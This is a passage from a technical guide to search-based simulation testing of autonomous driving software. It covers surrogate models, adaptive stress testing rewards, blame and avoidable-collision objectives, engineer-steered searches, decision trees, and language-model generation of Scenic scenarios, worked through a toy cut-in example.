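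A common way to define the "most promising" scenario is to subtract some multiple of the uncertainty from the surrogate's predicted gap and pick the scenario with the lowest result. Suppose the surrogate predicts a remaining gap of 4 ± 1 metres for one cut-in and 9 ± 5 metres for another. With a multiple of 1, the results are 3 and 4, so the algorithm runs the first cut-in. With a multiple of 2, they are 2 and −1, so it runs the second. Somebody has to choose the multiple, which determines how much of the budget goes to unexplored parts of the space.

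Engineers can also use a surrogate within another search algorithm. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) traces the combination of multi-objective search and neural-network surrogates to early work on driver assistance systems.

Bayesian optimisation works best with few parameters and a score that changes smoothly. Driving software often changes its behaviour abruptly, for example when a tracker reassigns a car to another lane. If the ADS fails only at gaps between 18 and 23 metres, and the first runs test gaps of 10 and 30 metres, a smooth surrogate model may confidently predict that every gap in between is safe. The team should therefore use some runs to test scenarios where the surrogate predicts no failures.

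### Adaptive stress testing

All these methods can choose a few numbers before the run starts. In traffic, other drivers keep making decisions, and a crash may depend on several of them in a row. Adaptive stress testing treats the traffic as an agent that acts at every time step and earns a reward for reaching a likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and its use on ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to cars.

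At each step the agent picks a disturbance x, such as another driver's braking or an error in a sensor reading, given the current state s. The reward is

- R_E if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one;
- log p(x | s) at every other step.

R_E is a fixed bonus, d measures how far the run was from a failure, and p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance according to a model of normal traffic. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable sequence that ends in a failure has the highest total reward.

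In one example, the toy ego vehicle is closing at 10 m/s when the other car crosses the line 14 metres ahead. If the other driver holds speed, the ego vehicle avoids a crash with 0.7 metres to spare. The agent controls the other driver's braking in half-second steps, and normal braking is assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Braking at b m/s² for one step then carries a penalty of b²/2 relative to holding speed.

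In one trajectory, the other driver brakes gently at 2 m/s² and the cars collide in the third step, for a total penalty of 6. In another, the driver brakes at 8 m/s² for one step and then holds speed. The cars again collide in the third step, but the penalty is 32. With a bonus of 100 for a collision, the total rewards are 94 and 68, so the agent learns to prefer gentle braking. The reward for the harmless run is −0.7. Without the bonus, the rewards for the crashes would be −6 and −32, and the agent would learn to avoid them.

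Koren and colleagues replaced the exact probability with a formula based on M, the distance of an action from the expected one. With a single action, M is simply the number of standard deviations. Their reward is 0 for a collision, −log(1 + M) for each step along the way, and −10,000 minus 1,000 times the final distance for a run with no collision. A later version by Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, uses −M for each step. These look like harmless simplifications, but they can change the answer:

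| Braking in three steps (m/s²) | Exact (−M²/2) | −M | −log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | −6 | −6 | −3.3 |
| 8, 0, 0 | −32 | −8 | −2.2 |

The gentle sequence is about 200 billion times as likely as the violent one under the exact formula. The violent one ranks higher in the last column because the logarithm penalizes each further increase in braking less than the one before. A team that used the formula in the last column could report a failure as the most likely one when it is almost impossible under the team's own traffic model.

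Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving model approaching a pedestrian crossing in three scenarios. They compared two ways of training the agent, tree search and deep reinforcement learning, by counting the simulator steps each needed. Tree search needed 491 million steps in the first scenario and 1.6 billion in the third, while reinforcement learning needed about a million or fewer. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs less than 1% of the steps tree search does, but in the second scenario tree search needed 1.85 million and reinforcement learning 800,000. The tree-search counts are also averages multiplied by 100 to allow for luck. Without that factor, tree search found a collision in the second scenario in about 18,500 steps, although a less likely one.

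They also report that the pedestrian was to blame in the first and third scenarios, so those collisions didn't show how to improve the car. In the second, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The reward treated any collision as a success, regardless of who was at fault or whether it was a scrape or a fatal crash. Once the agent had found a failure, it could increase its reward only by finding a more likely one.

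Adaptive stress testing suits failures that build up over time, if the team has a believable model of how other people drive. It can treat the simulator as a closed box, which is useful when a supplier delivers only compiled software. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems in parallel and looks for failures that occur in one but not the other. A team could use this version to look for crashes that a software update introduced.

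### What other rewards change

A likelihood term also helps when the search picks only a gap and a closing speed. Suppose recorded gaps average 30 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres, closing speeds average 3 m/s with a standard deviation of 4 m/s, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The toy vehicle's most likely crash is then a cut-in about 11 metres ahead with a closing speed of 9 m/s, which is over a hundred times as likely as the corner. Developers can learn something from that crash, but the result depends on the recordings. If the recording cars drove mostly in light traffic, short gaps will look rarer than they are. A search for likely failures also gives low priority to rare failures that kill people.

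**Traffic rules.** The team can instead restrict what the other car may do. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the other driver must leave a TTC of at least 1 second, the search for the smallest remaining gap ends at a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 15 m/s. If the minimum is 1.2 seconds, it ends at 18 metres and the same speed. Both searches end at the limit the team set, so that limit largely determines the result. Constraints work well for excluding nonsensical scenarios, such as a car driving through a wall. They are riskier when they exclude rude driving, because some people do cut in rudely and the ADS will meet them.

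Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to avoid rewarding the agent for collisions that were not the car's fault. RSS is a set of formal driving rules under which no collisions occur if everybody follows them. It defines safe lengthwise and sideways distances. When both distances become unsafe, each road user must make a "proper response", such as braking at a set minimum rate. They calculated the share of time steps in which the car's response was improper, and counted a collision as a success for the agent only if that share exceeded a threshold.

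They trained one agent with the ordinary reward and one with the RSS reward, on a crossing with a single pedestrian, and sampled 1,000 action sequences. With the ordinary reward, the car had done nothing improper in the most common collisions. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to miss a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, and it failed to stop.

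For runs that end without a qualifying collision, the printed formula gives a lower reward the more improperly the car behaved. This is the opposite of the stated aim and is presumably a misprint. The same mistake in code would steer the search towards scenarios in which the car drives carefully, and the team might conclude that the car was safe.

Blame works less well as a guide for the cut-in. With the settings that Corso and colleagues used, zero response time and braking of 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) for both cars, the safe lengthwise distance is (v₁² − v₂²)/13.7, where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. For cars at 30 and 20 m/s, this is 36 metres. A car that cuts in 12 metres ahead was therefore already too close lengthwise while still in its own lane, and the sideways distance becomes unsafe last. In that case the rules require only a sideways response, which the ego vehicle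 makes by staying straight in its lane. The toy vehicle needs 13.3 metres, so it crashes, but under RSS it is not to blame. The same holds for every crash it can have in this test space, so a search with this reward would find nothing. A vehicle that reacted sooner would have avoided many of those crashes, which would matter more to its passengers than who was at fault.

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the vehicle could have avoided a collision. They worked with an industrial path planner, a program that lists possible paths, scores them with a weighted cost function and chooses the one with the lowest score. A collision counts as avoidable if the same planner with different weights does not crash, so the definition requires no expert judgement or theory of blame.

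They compared two evolutionary searches. The sequential one, based on industrial practice, first finds a collision and then looks for planner weights that avoid it. The combined one looks for both at once. *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the combined search's two objectives, which are to make the difference in danger between the two versions of the planner as large as possible and to change the weights as little as possible. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, including some where the sequential search found none. The sequential search can fail because its first stage may settle on collisions so severe that no weights would help.

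The toy vehicle shows why. Suppose its alternative setting reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 0.2v + v²/16 metres to stop. A sequential search for the smallest gap goes to the corner, where the alternative crashes too. Even after one generation, the alternative avoids the crashes in Child 1 and Child 3 but not the one in Child 2, which had the best score. A search for the largest difference in impact speed between the two settings ends at 17 metres and 15 m/s, where the original hits the other car at 10.5 m/s and the alternative just misses it. Random sampling does better than the search for the smallest gap, since the alternative avoids slightly over half of the crashes that random sampling finds.

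The alternative weights may prevent one collision but cause others, which Calò and colleagues call overfitting. In a follow-up, they searched for weights that prevent several collisions together. The definition can also miss avoidable crashes, because a better planner might avoid a crash that no set of weights prevents.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a cruder test. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. In one set-up, 40% of the collisions its own generator found were avoidable, compared with 24% for an older generator. With a different controller driving the car, the new generator's share rose to 84%. A team therefore cannot judge a search by its share of avoidable collisions without saying which vehicle it tested.

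**Diversity.** Even a sensible objective may produce the same crash over and over. Corso and colleagues tested a second reward, separate from RSS, that pays more for a failure whose path differs from those already found. Two cars approached a crossing with two pedestrians, and each search returned 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car causes conflict with pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
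| Pedestrian causes conflict with car | 25 | 15 |
| Conflict between the two cars | 0 | 6 |

The ordinary search found the same situation 25 times, with a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. The search with the diversity reward found two more types of failure, although the pedestrian still caused most of the failures it found. Corso and colleagues left combining the diversity and RSS rewards to future work.

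The range of crashes a search finds also depends on how it measures the difference between scenarios. Javanmardi and colleagues compare scenarios at their most dangerous moment, using the angle between the vehicles and their relative position. Their evolutionary search goes through the population from the most to the least dangerous scenario and protects each one that differs enough from those already protected. At an intersection, one run ended with four distinct collisions, including front-end, side and rear-end impacts. A search that instead protects scenarios with different parameter values may protect several that lead to the same crash. In the cut-in, gaps of 5 and 7 metres at 15 m/s produce the same crash, because the toy vehicle hits the other car at full closing speed before starting to brake. In Javanmardi and colleagues' experiments, the ego vehicle drove at a constant 5 m/s and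 never reacted, so the results don't show how well the search works on a real ADS.

### How the methods compare

A fair comparison needs the same vehicle, simulator and number of runs, and few studies provide all three. *SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) comes fairly close. It tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in 31,413 simulated runs on three maps of places in California. Its evolutionary search describes each road user by ten values, including start, destination, speed, size and type, and can change any of them, whereas older searches mostly swapped whole road users between scenarios. Constraints keep the scenarios plausible, for example by limiting cars to speeds between 8 and 110 km/h and making them follow the direction of traffic.

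Their search looked for five kinds of violation: collisions, speeding, unsafe lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking. After software removed duplicates, the full search had found 1,026 violations, the older kind of evolutionary search 831 and random testing 826. The full search therefore found 24% more violations than random testing, while the older kind found less than 1% more. People decided which values the search could change before it started, and that choice made the difference. The totals include uncomfortable rides as well as crashes.

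Other methods steer the traffic towards different goals. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm to change the manoeuvres of other vehicles and reduce the ego vehicle's margin of safety. *MOSAT* (2022) uses several objectives and builds its scenarios from sequences of manoeuvres. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *From Conflicts to Collisions* that existing searches mainly favour scenarios already close to a collision, which leaves many other hazardous situations unexplored. Their two-stage method uses conflicts as an intermediate step towards collisions.

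The more recent *Teach-to-Crash* compares generators by the number of avoidable collisions they find per 100 scenarios run. In one set-up, its own generator found about 37, with a spread of 18 either way. That was 53% more than PAFOT, which models the movements of surrounding traffic by position, and three times as many as ChatScene. Given the spread, the lead over PAFOT is less certain than the lead over ChatScene.

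Even avoidable collisions may share a cause. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, ran 20,635 tests on Apollo and found 520 hazardous behaviours. They grouped these into 156 distinct cases, which they traced manually to 15 root causes. They wrote patches for four of the causes, and those problems disappeared. Their search also counted getting stuck and failing to reach the destination as failures, which is sensible, since a search only for collisions tends to miss a car that refuses to move.

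No search method is best in every case. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) ran 100 experiments with an optimiser and 100 with a method that grows a tree of possible situations, each limited to 30 minutes. The optimiser sometimes got stuck in a scenario that no small change could make more dangerous, although more dangerous ones existed elsewhere. When it started close to a dangerous scenario, it homed in on it better than the tree method did. The paper suggests using the tree first and the optimiser afterwards. *Drivora* (2026) offers a common platform with 12 driving systems on which researchers could compare methods more broadly, but leaves that comparison to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, a team has good reason to try two methods on its own vehicle, plus random sampling.

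### Decisions that need a written reason

A record for the cut-in could look like this. The figures assume one minute per simulation, as before.

| Decision | Choice | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Largest difference in impact speed between the current planner and an alternative setting, with protection for crashes that differ in impact speed | The smallest gap leads to crashes that nobody could avoid |
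| Constraints | The existing ranges, and the other car at 10 m/s or more; no rule of courtesy | Drivers do cut in too close |
| Budget | 2,000 scenarios for each of ten searches, plus 2,000 random ones, all run with both settings | 44,000 simulations take just over seven hours on a hundred machines, so they fit into one night |
| Stopping rule | Use the whole budget, even after a crash | The first crash does not show how many other kinds there are |
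| Random seeds | 1 to 10, fixed in advance, with all ten results reported | One search may be lucky |

The person who writes the objective should work out, by hand or with a toy model, which scenario would get the highest score. If that scenario is useless, a long search will probably converge on it. This check takes about an hour and needs no simulator.

Budgets are hard to compare between methods because the number of simulations in a "generation" or an "iteration" varies. Javanmardi and colleagues ran 60 generations of 500 scenarios, or about 30,000 simulations for each search. On a full simulator at one minute each, that would take about three weeks on one machine. The record should therefore state the number of simulations, and any comparison should give each method the same number.

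The team should fix the stopping rule before it sees any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop searching its own software as soon as the search has found no new failures for a while. Convergence does not show that the search has found every kind of crash. In experiments by Javanmardi and colleagues, the population's average score caught up with the best score after about 50 generations, which showed only that the search had settled.

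A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed reproduces the same random choices, and a different seed can change the result a great deal. The 40% figure for avoidable collisions in *Teach-to-Crash* is an average, with a spread of 18 percentage points either way. Javanmardi and colleagues repeated each search ten times with new seeds, which seems a reasonable minimum. Seeds also let engineers replay a failure. In one form of adaptive stress testing, Lee and colleagues have the agent choose seeds instead of disturbances, so the list of seeds is enough to reproduce the crash. This works only if every random process in the simulator takes its numbers from those seeds, so the team should replay a few failures before relying on the list.

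## Correcting the search while it runs

The written record fixes the objective before the first run, but a few hundred simulations may show that the objective was a poor choice. The team can let the search finish and then start again, or it can pause the search between rounds, look at the results and change the direction. *Interactivity in the Generation of Test Cases with Evolutionary Computation* (Ramírez, Delgado-Pérez et al., 2021) lists what a team has to decide about such pauses: whether the tester scores tests, edits them, picks between them or changes the weights of the objectives; when the search pauses; how long the feedback counts; and whether the tester can take it back.

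### Changing the weights

Marculescu, Feldt and colleagues, in *An Initial Industrial Evaluation of Interactive Search-Based Testing for Embedded Software*, built a tool for specialists who know the product but not the search algorithm. The tool runs an evolutionary search for 300 steps, then stops and plots the latest tests against the objectives. The specialist can open any test, export the interesting ones, and set a weight between 0 and 1 for each objective. The search then resumes with a new score for each test:

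score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the test's result on the first objective, scaled so that units do not matter, and w₁ is that objective's weight. Setting a weight to zero switches off its objective.

Weights are easy to set, but their effect can be surprising. Suppose the search for cut-ins has two objectives, a high impact speed and a long gap, so that an engineer can steer it away from unavoidable crashes. Each objective is scaled from 0 to 1 over its range. With both weights at 1, the toy vehicle's best-scoring scenario has a gap of 7.5 metres and a closing speed of 15 m/s, and the vehicle hits at that speed. If the engineer lowers the weight of impact speed to 0.9, the best-scoring scenario has a gap of 60 metres and no crash. No pair of weights gives the top score to a crash at 10 or 20 metres.

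A specialist also cannot give weight to an objective that nobody has programmed. *Transferring Interactive Search-Based Software Testing to Industry* (Marculescu, Feldt and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of the tool in which programmers still had to add new objectives by hand. The developers had learned from experience that a list drawn up in advance is unlikely to be complete.

### Trials with engineers and students

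The first evaluation took place at a company that makes off-highway vehicles and their components. The software under test was a small control module that smooths sudden changes in a signal, for example to protect a motor. Five engineers each had 15 minutes to create tests with the tool, using eleven objectives such as the largest jump in the output. One was interrupted. The other four all produced tests, and three would have added some of them to the regular set. The engineers considered the tests less good than handwritten ones but thought they explored different and important behaviour. One engineer described a test with large swings in the input as "something a human tester may not think to check for".

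Marculescu and colleagues then replaced the engineers with scripts and ran four patterns of weighting 30 times each. Equal, unchanging weights did worst. A pattern modelled on a real engineer's changes did nearly as well as one that favoured the right objectives from the start. But the comparison used the five objectives that these patterns favoured, while the equal weights spread the effort over all eleven, so they could be expected to do worse.

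The same research group followed this with a controlled experiment, *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (2015). Fifty-eight master's students tested a program library that sorts points into clusters. Each spent 45 minutes with the interactive tool and 45 minutes writing tests by hand, in random order, and tried to cover as many interesting behaviours as possible. The researchers sorted the saved tests into six groups by behaviour:

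| Group | Tests from the interactive tool | Tests written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,392 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 293 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 75 |
| 6 | 0 | 58 |

Each method reached behaviour that the other missed, which is a good reason to use both. The experiment did not measure how many faults the tests would find.

It also compared the students' searches with searches that kept all weights equal, and this time the equal weights did better overall. The likely reason is again how the results were measured. The comparison covered all six objectives, which suits equal weights, whereas the students had favoured some objectives over others. Neither comparison shows whether steering finds more of the failures that matter to a team.

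None of this software drove a vehicle, so it is only an inference that interactive search would help in testing an ADS. The inference is very uncertain because a specialist can understand a signal on a graph much faster than a traffic scene with several cars.

Even with simple signals, the results were hard to understand. In the 2018 study, Marculescu and colleagues planted 15 faults in copies of a similar module and had three other engineers examine five of the faulty copies for an hour or two each. The researchers concluded that the tool could produce useful tests but needed better ways of presenting them to its users. An engineer who overlooks a fault-revealing test may steer the search away from it.

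*InterEvo-TR* (Delgado-Pérez, Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) limits the damage a poor judgement can do. The tool writes tests for Java code and pauses for a tester to judge their readability, comparing only tests that reach the same part of the code. It keeps the most readable one and uses it as a parent for new tests, but the final set still reaches everything the search had reached. Thirty-nine people tried it, including 14 professional developers, and the researchers judged its way of choosing and presenting tests effective. A team testing cut-ins could borrow the design by letting engineers choose which of several similar crashes goes to the developers, while the search keeps its original objective.

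### Trees that describe dangerous regions

An engineer may want to find crashes in a particular region of the test space, such as gaps of 10 to 20 metres. A decision tree describes such regions directly, while weights are an awkward way to specify them. The tree splits the scenarios by one condition at a time, such as "gap under 20 metres", so that each final group, or leaf, contains mostly crashes or mostly safe runs.

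Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, combined such trees with NSGA-II, the multi-objective search described earlier. Briand (2018), in *Automated Testing of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. Generate a varied first set of scenarios, simulate them and label each one critical or non-critical.
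2. Build a decision tree from the labels.
3. Run the evolutionary search inside each leaf where more than half of the scenarios are critical.
4. Add the new scenarios to the old ones and rebuild the tree, or stop if time has run out.

The researchers tested an automatic emergency braking system with the Luxembourg company IEE. Four variables described the road and weather, and five described the car's speed and a pedestrian's speed, position and direction. A scenario was critical if the system recognised the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit the pedestrian at over 30 km/h. Each simulation took about 1.2 minutes. They ran the new method and plain NSGA-II 15 times each, for 24 hours per run.

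One early tree began with 1,200 scenarios, 21% of them critical. The share was 41% on bends with a radius of 10 to 40 metres and 2% on all other roads. Two more conditions, on the pedestrian's speed and direction, led to a leaf of 230 scenarios, 69% of them critical. Over all runs, the tree-guided search produced 731 distinct critical scenarios, 78% more than the 411 produced by plain NSGA-II. The dangerous regions shrank from 17.2% of the test space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last, and the share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. The 89% figure comes from the same scenarios used to build the trees, so it measures how well a tree describes past runs, not how well it would predict new ones.

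The algorithm can run without human help, but people can read its trees and object to them. In the early results, bends did not appear among the dangerous regions, which made little sense because a pedestrian on a bend enters the camera's view late. The researchers investigated and found that an error in the sensor's TTC output had caused some collisions to count as non-critical. A longer search would have kept using the wrong labels. Three IEE engineers, one of whom had worked on the research, later found the regions easy to understand and suggested a camera with a wider view or a second camera.

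For the toy vehicle in the cut-in, 1,000 scenarios spread evenly over gap and closing speed would give a tree like this, with the limits set at round numbers:

```
All scenarios: 1,000, of which 109 crash (11%)
|
+-- gap 20 m or more: 727, of which 8 crash (1%)
|
+-- gap under 20 m: 273, of which 101 crash (37%)
    |
    +-- closing speed under 9 m/s: 164, of which 13 crash (8%)
    |
    +-- closing speed 9 m/s or more: 109, of which 88 crash (81%)
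```

The next round would search only the last leaf, which has 81% of the crashes in 11% of the space. The alternative setting from the previous section, which reacts sooner and brakes harder, never needs a gap of more than 17.1 metres. It would therefore avoid all eight crashes at gaps of 20 metres or more, but only about 40 of the 88 in the last leaf. The algorithm would abandon a branch in which the developers could fix every crash. An engineer who reads the tree can keep that branch open, or change the label from "crash" to "avoidable crash" and rebuild the tree.

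The rule that more than half of a leaf must be critical has a similar weakness. A fault that causes a crash in one run out of ten across a wide region may never produce a qualifying leaf.

### Explaining a failure before looking for more

A tree gives the conditions under which the vehicle fails, but not what went wrong inside the software. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, June 2026) argues that a search should find this out before it generates more scenarios, because two identical collisions can have different causes. Its system, meant for driving software based on neural networks, records which parts of the camera image influence each decision, how uncertain the decision is, and how abruptly the steering and pedals change. A vision-language model reviews the suspicious moments and writes a diagnosis, which a language model turns into new scenarios. After checks remove impossible scenes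 and unavoidable collisions, the driving software trains on the remaining scenarios and the cycle repeats.

In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the road. The software kept accelerating gently and braked fully only in the last of the frames shown. This was diagnosed as hesitation, so the new scenarios required early braking. After retraining, the software released the accelerator and braked steadily from early on.

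In test scenarios with a cut-in from the left, four driving models completed 23% to 40% without an infraction before retraining and 80% to 93% after retraining on SPHINX's scenarios. Retraining on scenarios from two other generators that also use language models led to lower rates, 55% to 70% for LLM-Attacker and 38% to 55% for ChatScene. However, the test scenarios came from all three generators, so the models retrained on SPHINX's scenarios were tested partly on scenarios from the same generator. The figures also measure how much the driving improved, not how many failures a search finds in a finished ADS.

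It is less certain that the diagnoses are right. In a sequence of 13 frames, hiding the image regions that the system had marked as important changed the steering, while hiding random patches hardly changed it. This supports the system's choice of regions, but the written explanation could still be wrong, and Do and colleagues describe no step at which a person checks it. A team could easily add one. If a cut-in crash leads to the diagnosis "braked late", an engineer can look in the log and may find that the tracker still placed the other car in the next lane for 1.8 seconds while that car drifted across the line. The next round should then concentrate on slow drifts, which "braked late" alone would not have suggested.

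### Fatigue, inconsistency and familiar failures

People tire of judging tests long before a computer stops generating them. In the experiment with students, they filled in a standard NASA workload questionnaire after each session. After the first session, those who had used the interactive tool reported more mental demand and effort than those who had worked by hand. After the second, only the difference in effort was statistically significant. Students who used the tool did not report more frustration. The sessions lasted 45 minutes and involved a simple program.

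Tired people also judge less consistently, and different people judge differently even when rested. Marculescu and colleagues found that engineers disagreed even when they worked on similar projects in the same company. One concentrated on a few objectives and extreme values, another compared pairs of tests that differed in only one respect, and a third changed the weights often and looked for outliers. *InterEvo-TR* displays a tester's earlier scores beside new tests, which helps the tester score consistently but may also hide that the tester's opinion has changed.

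Steering towards familiar failures is probably the most serious drawback, because nobody notices it at the time. The engineer who looked at extreme values did so because most earlier faults had turned up there. *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* suggests another cause: objectives that improve quickly attract more of the tester's attention. In a cut-in search, impact speed may rise within minutes while a subtler objective, such as late recognition of a slow drift, hardly improves. An engineer can easily mistake the rise in impact speed for progress and give the subtler objective less weight.

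Keeping pauses few and far apart helps reduce fatigue for the people judging the tests. In one example, Ramírez and colleagues allowed at most three pauses, at least ten generations apart, with no more than three candidates to judge at each. The first pause came only after the search had covered 88% of its goals on its own. Delgado-Pérez and colleagues also avoid asking anyone to rate the same test twice.

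To guard against steering bias, part of the budget should run without the engineer's changes. The cut-in plan had ten searches of 2,000 scenarios each, all run with both settings. The team could pause all ten after 500, 1,000 and 1,500 scenarios and apply the engineer's changes to only five. Half is a large share to leave unsteered, but it allows a fair comparison. If the steered searches find no more kinds of avoidable crash than the others, the engineer's time is better spent on other work. With the pauses, the work no longer fits into one night. On a hundred machines, each 500-scenario stage of the ten searches takes an hour and forty minutes, so the searches fill a working day.

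A log of every change makes it possible to spot bias afterwards. Each entry needs a name and a time as well as the details shown in these invented examples:

| Pause | What the engineer saw | Change to the five steered searches | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scenarios | Most crashes near a gap of 17 m, closing at 15 m/s | Closing speed limited to 12 m/s until the next pause | To see whether slower cut-ins fail too |
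| 1,000 scenarios | Crashes near a gap of 11 m, closing at 12 m/s; in one, the tracker noticed the other car late | Limit removed; lateral speed fixed at 0.5 m/s until the next pause | To test slow drifts |
| 1,500 scenarios | Late braking in many slow drifts | Lateral speed free again | The developers have enough examples to investigate |

The changes in the first two rows expire at the next pause, so a bad change wastes at most a quarter of a search. The log is also needed to repeat a search that somebody has steered, because the random seed alone no longer reproduces it.

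## Using language models to write and vary scenarios

In the searches described so far, people wrote the scenario and an algorithm chose the numbers, such as gaps and closing speeds. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can write the scenario too. If someone asks it how to make a cut-in harder, it may well suggest adding a lorry that hides the other car, which a search over those numbers could not do.

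*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies, 77 of them published since 2023. Language models were the most common kind of generative AI in these studies, and about three quarters of the studies that used them relied on OpenAI's GPT models.

### From a request to a running test

Suppose the developers want to know whether the alternative setting, with its quicker and harder braking, prevents a crash that the toy vehicle cannot avoid. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the toy vehicle needs a gap of 13.3 metres to avoid a crash and the alternative needs 8.3 metres, so only the toy vehicle should crash if a car cuts in 12 metres ahead. An engineer types: "On a dry motorway in daylight, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s. A car in the lane to the left, doing 20 m/s, moves over at 1 m/s and cuts in 12 metres ahead."

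Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, describe a system that turns such requests into Scenic code for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The first four steps below follow their design, and the other three complete the process:

1. The model breaks the request into short statements about the road, the ego vehicle, the other car, and the conditions for starting and ending the run. The engineer can correct these in a chat before any code exists. They are worth reading, since the survey by Song and colleagues cites a traffic generator that could misunderstand "cut in" itself.
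2. For each statement, the program retrieves the three most similar pieces of code from a library of Scenic examples. For the other car, one might be a lane change from an overtaking scenario.
3. The model drafts the code piece by piece, starting with the road. Each time it receives the pieces already written, so that they fit together.
4. Scenic compiles the draft and the simulator runs it. If the draft calls a function named `cut_in` that does not exist, the run stops with an error.
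5. The program returns the error message to the model, which repairs the draft by using an ordinary lane change instead.
6. Once the scenario runs, a person or a program scores it against the request.
7. The team varies it, for example by replacing the 12 metres with a range.

An older system, ScenicNL, already uses compiler messages for repair. Chat2Scenic leaves feedback from the simulator to future work.

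Its 123 test descriptions come from American crash data, UN vehicle regulations and a public driving challenge. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models compared, none of the scenarios ran without instructions or examples. Instructions on Scenic's syntax raised the share that ran to 12%, a fixed set of examples raised it to 47%, and reasoning steps and retrieved code raised it to 76%. Adding passages from the documentation lowered it to 57%, so examples seem to help more than documentation.

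The same test included ChatScene (2024), which assembles scenarios from stored snippets. Even with Gemini 3 Flash, only 30% of its scenarios ran. Newer work still uses ChatScene as a baseline, but outperforming it is now weak evidence that a method works well.

In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) leave the model much less to write. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini takes the summary and sketch from a crash report, along with relevant traffic rules, and fills in a form covering the weather, the road, each vehicle's position and behaviour, and the rule someone broke. The same model then checks the form against the report. Ordinary software turns the form into Scenic code, using templates for straight roads, curves and two kinds of junction. It also replaces single values with ranges, such as 8 to 12 m/s for a speed of 10 m/s, and draws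 2,000 variations of each scenario. The pipeline extends an earlier system, TARGET, which starts from traffic rules instead of crash reports.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (University of York, 2026) use two language models to generate scenarios from a description of the ODD and the system's requirements. Qwen3-Coder 30B writes four scenarios at a time, then revises them after Nemotron 3 33B critiques them. The simulator runs each scenario 50 times, and ordinary code selects the next request. If the system succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, collided more than 24 times or reached less than three quarters of its targets, the code requests similar scenarios. Otherwise, it requests scenarios that differ from the recent ones. The system under test is a robot that must visit numbered tiles in order without hitting fixed obstacles, in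 a circular room with no traffic.

Qwen3-Coder 30B produced no running scenarios in the Chat2Scenic comparison. It probably succeeded at York because there it only had to put coordinates into a fixed format. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that open models of 20 to 35 billion parameters matched commercial ones on most tasks. When the system generates a scenario, the model fills in a form with the place, road types, traffic density and vehicle mix, and other software builds the scene. A team that wants to run a small model on its own machines should therefore have it fill in a form and leave the code to other software.

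Language models are less suited to choosing the numbers. The survey by Song and colleagues reports that they tend to produce common patterns and handle small numerical differences poorly, and these differences matter near the boundary between a crash and a near miss. One study in the survey used the model's ranges for values such as cut-in distance only when the model's confidence was high enough, and used default ranges otherwise. The team already has ranges for the cut-in, with written reasons for them. The language model can propose a hidden car or a motorcycle, and the search algorithm can choose the gaps and speeds.

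### Four checks that people confuse

A generated scenario has to pass four checks, and a high score on one says little about the others.

| Check | How the cut-in could fail | What software can check | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | It calls a function that does not exist | All of it | Nothing |
| The scene matches the request | The gap is 12 metres at the wrong moment | Anything the simulator records as a number | Vague words such as "aggressive", and details the request left out |
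| The behaviour is plausible | The other car jumps sideways, or its driver weaves for no reason | Limits on acceleration, grip and turning | Whether real drivers do this, unless recordings show it |
| The test serves its purpose | No setting could avoid the crash | Whether two versions of the ADS get different results | What the test is meant to find out |

Here is an invented draft of the cut-in, in simplified notation:

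```
ego:    30 m/s
other:  starts 12 m ahead of ego, one lane to the left, at 20 m/s
        changes to ego's lane at 1 m/s sideways
```

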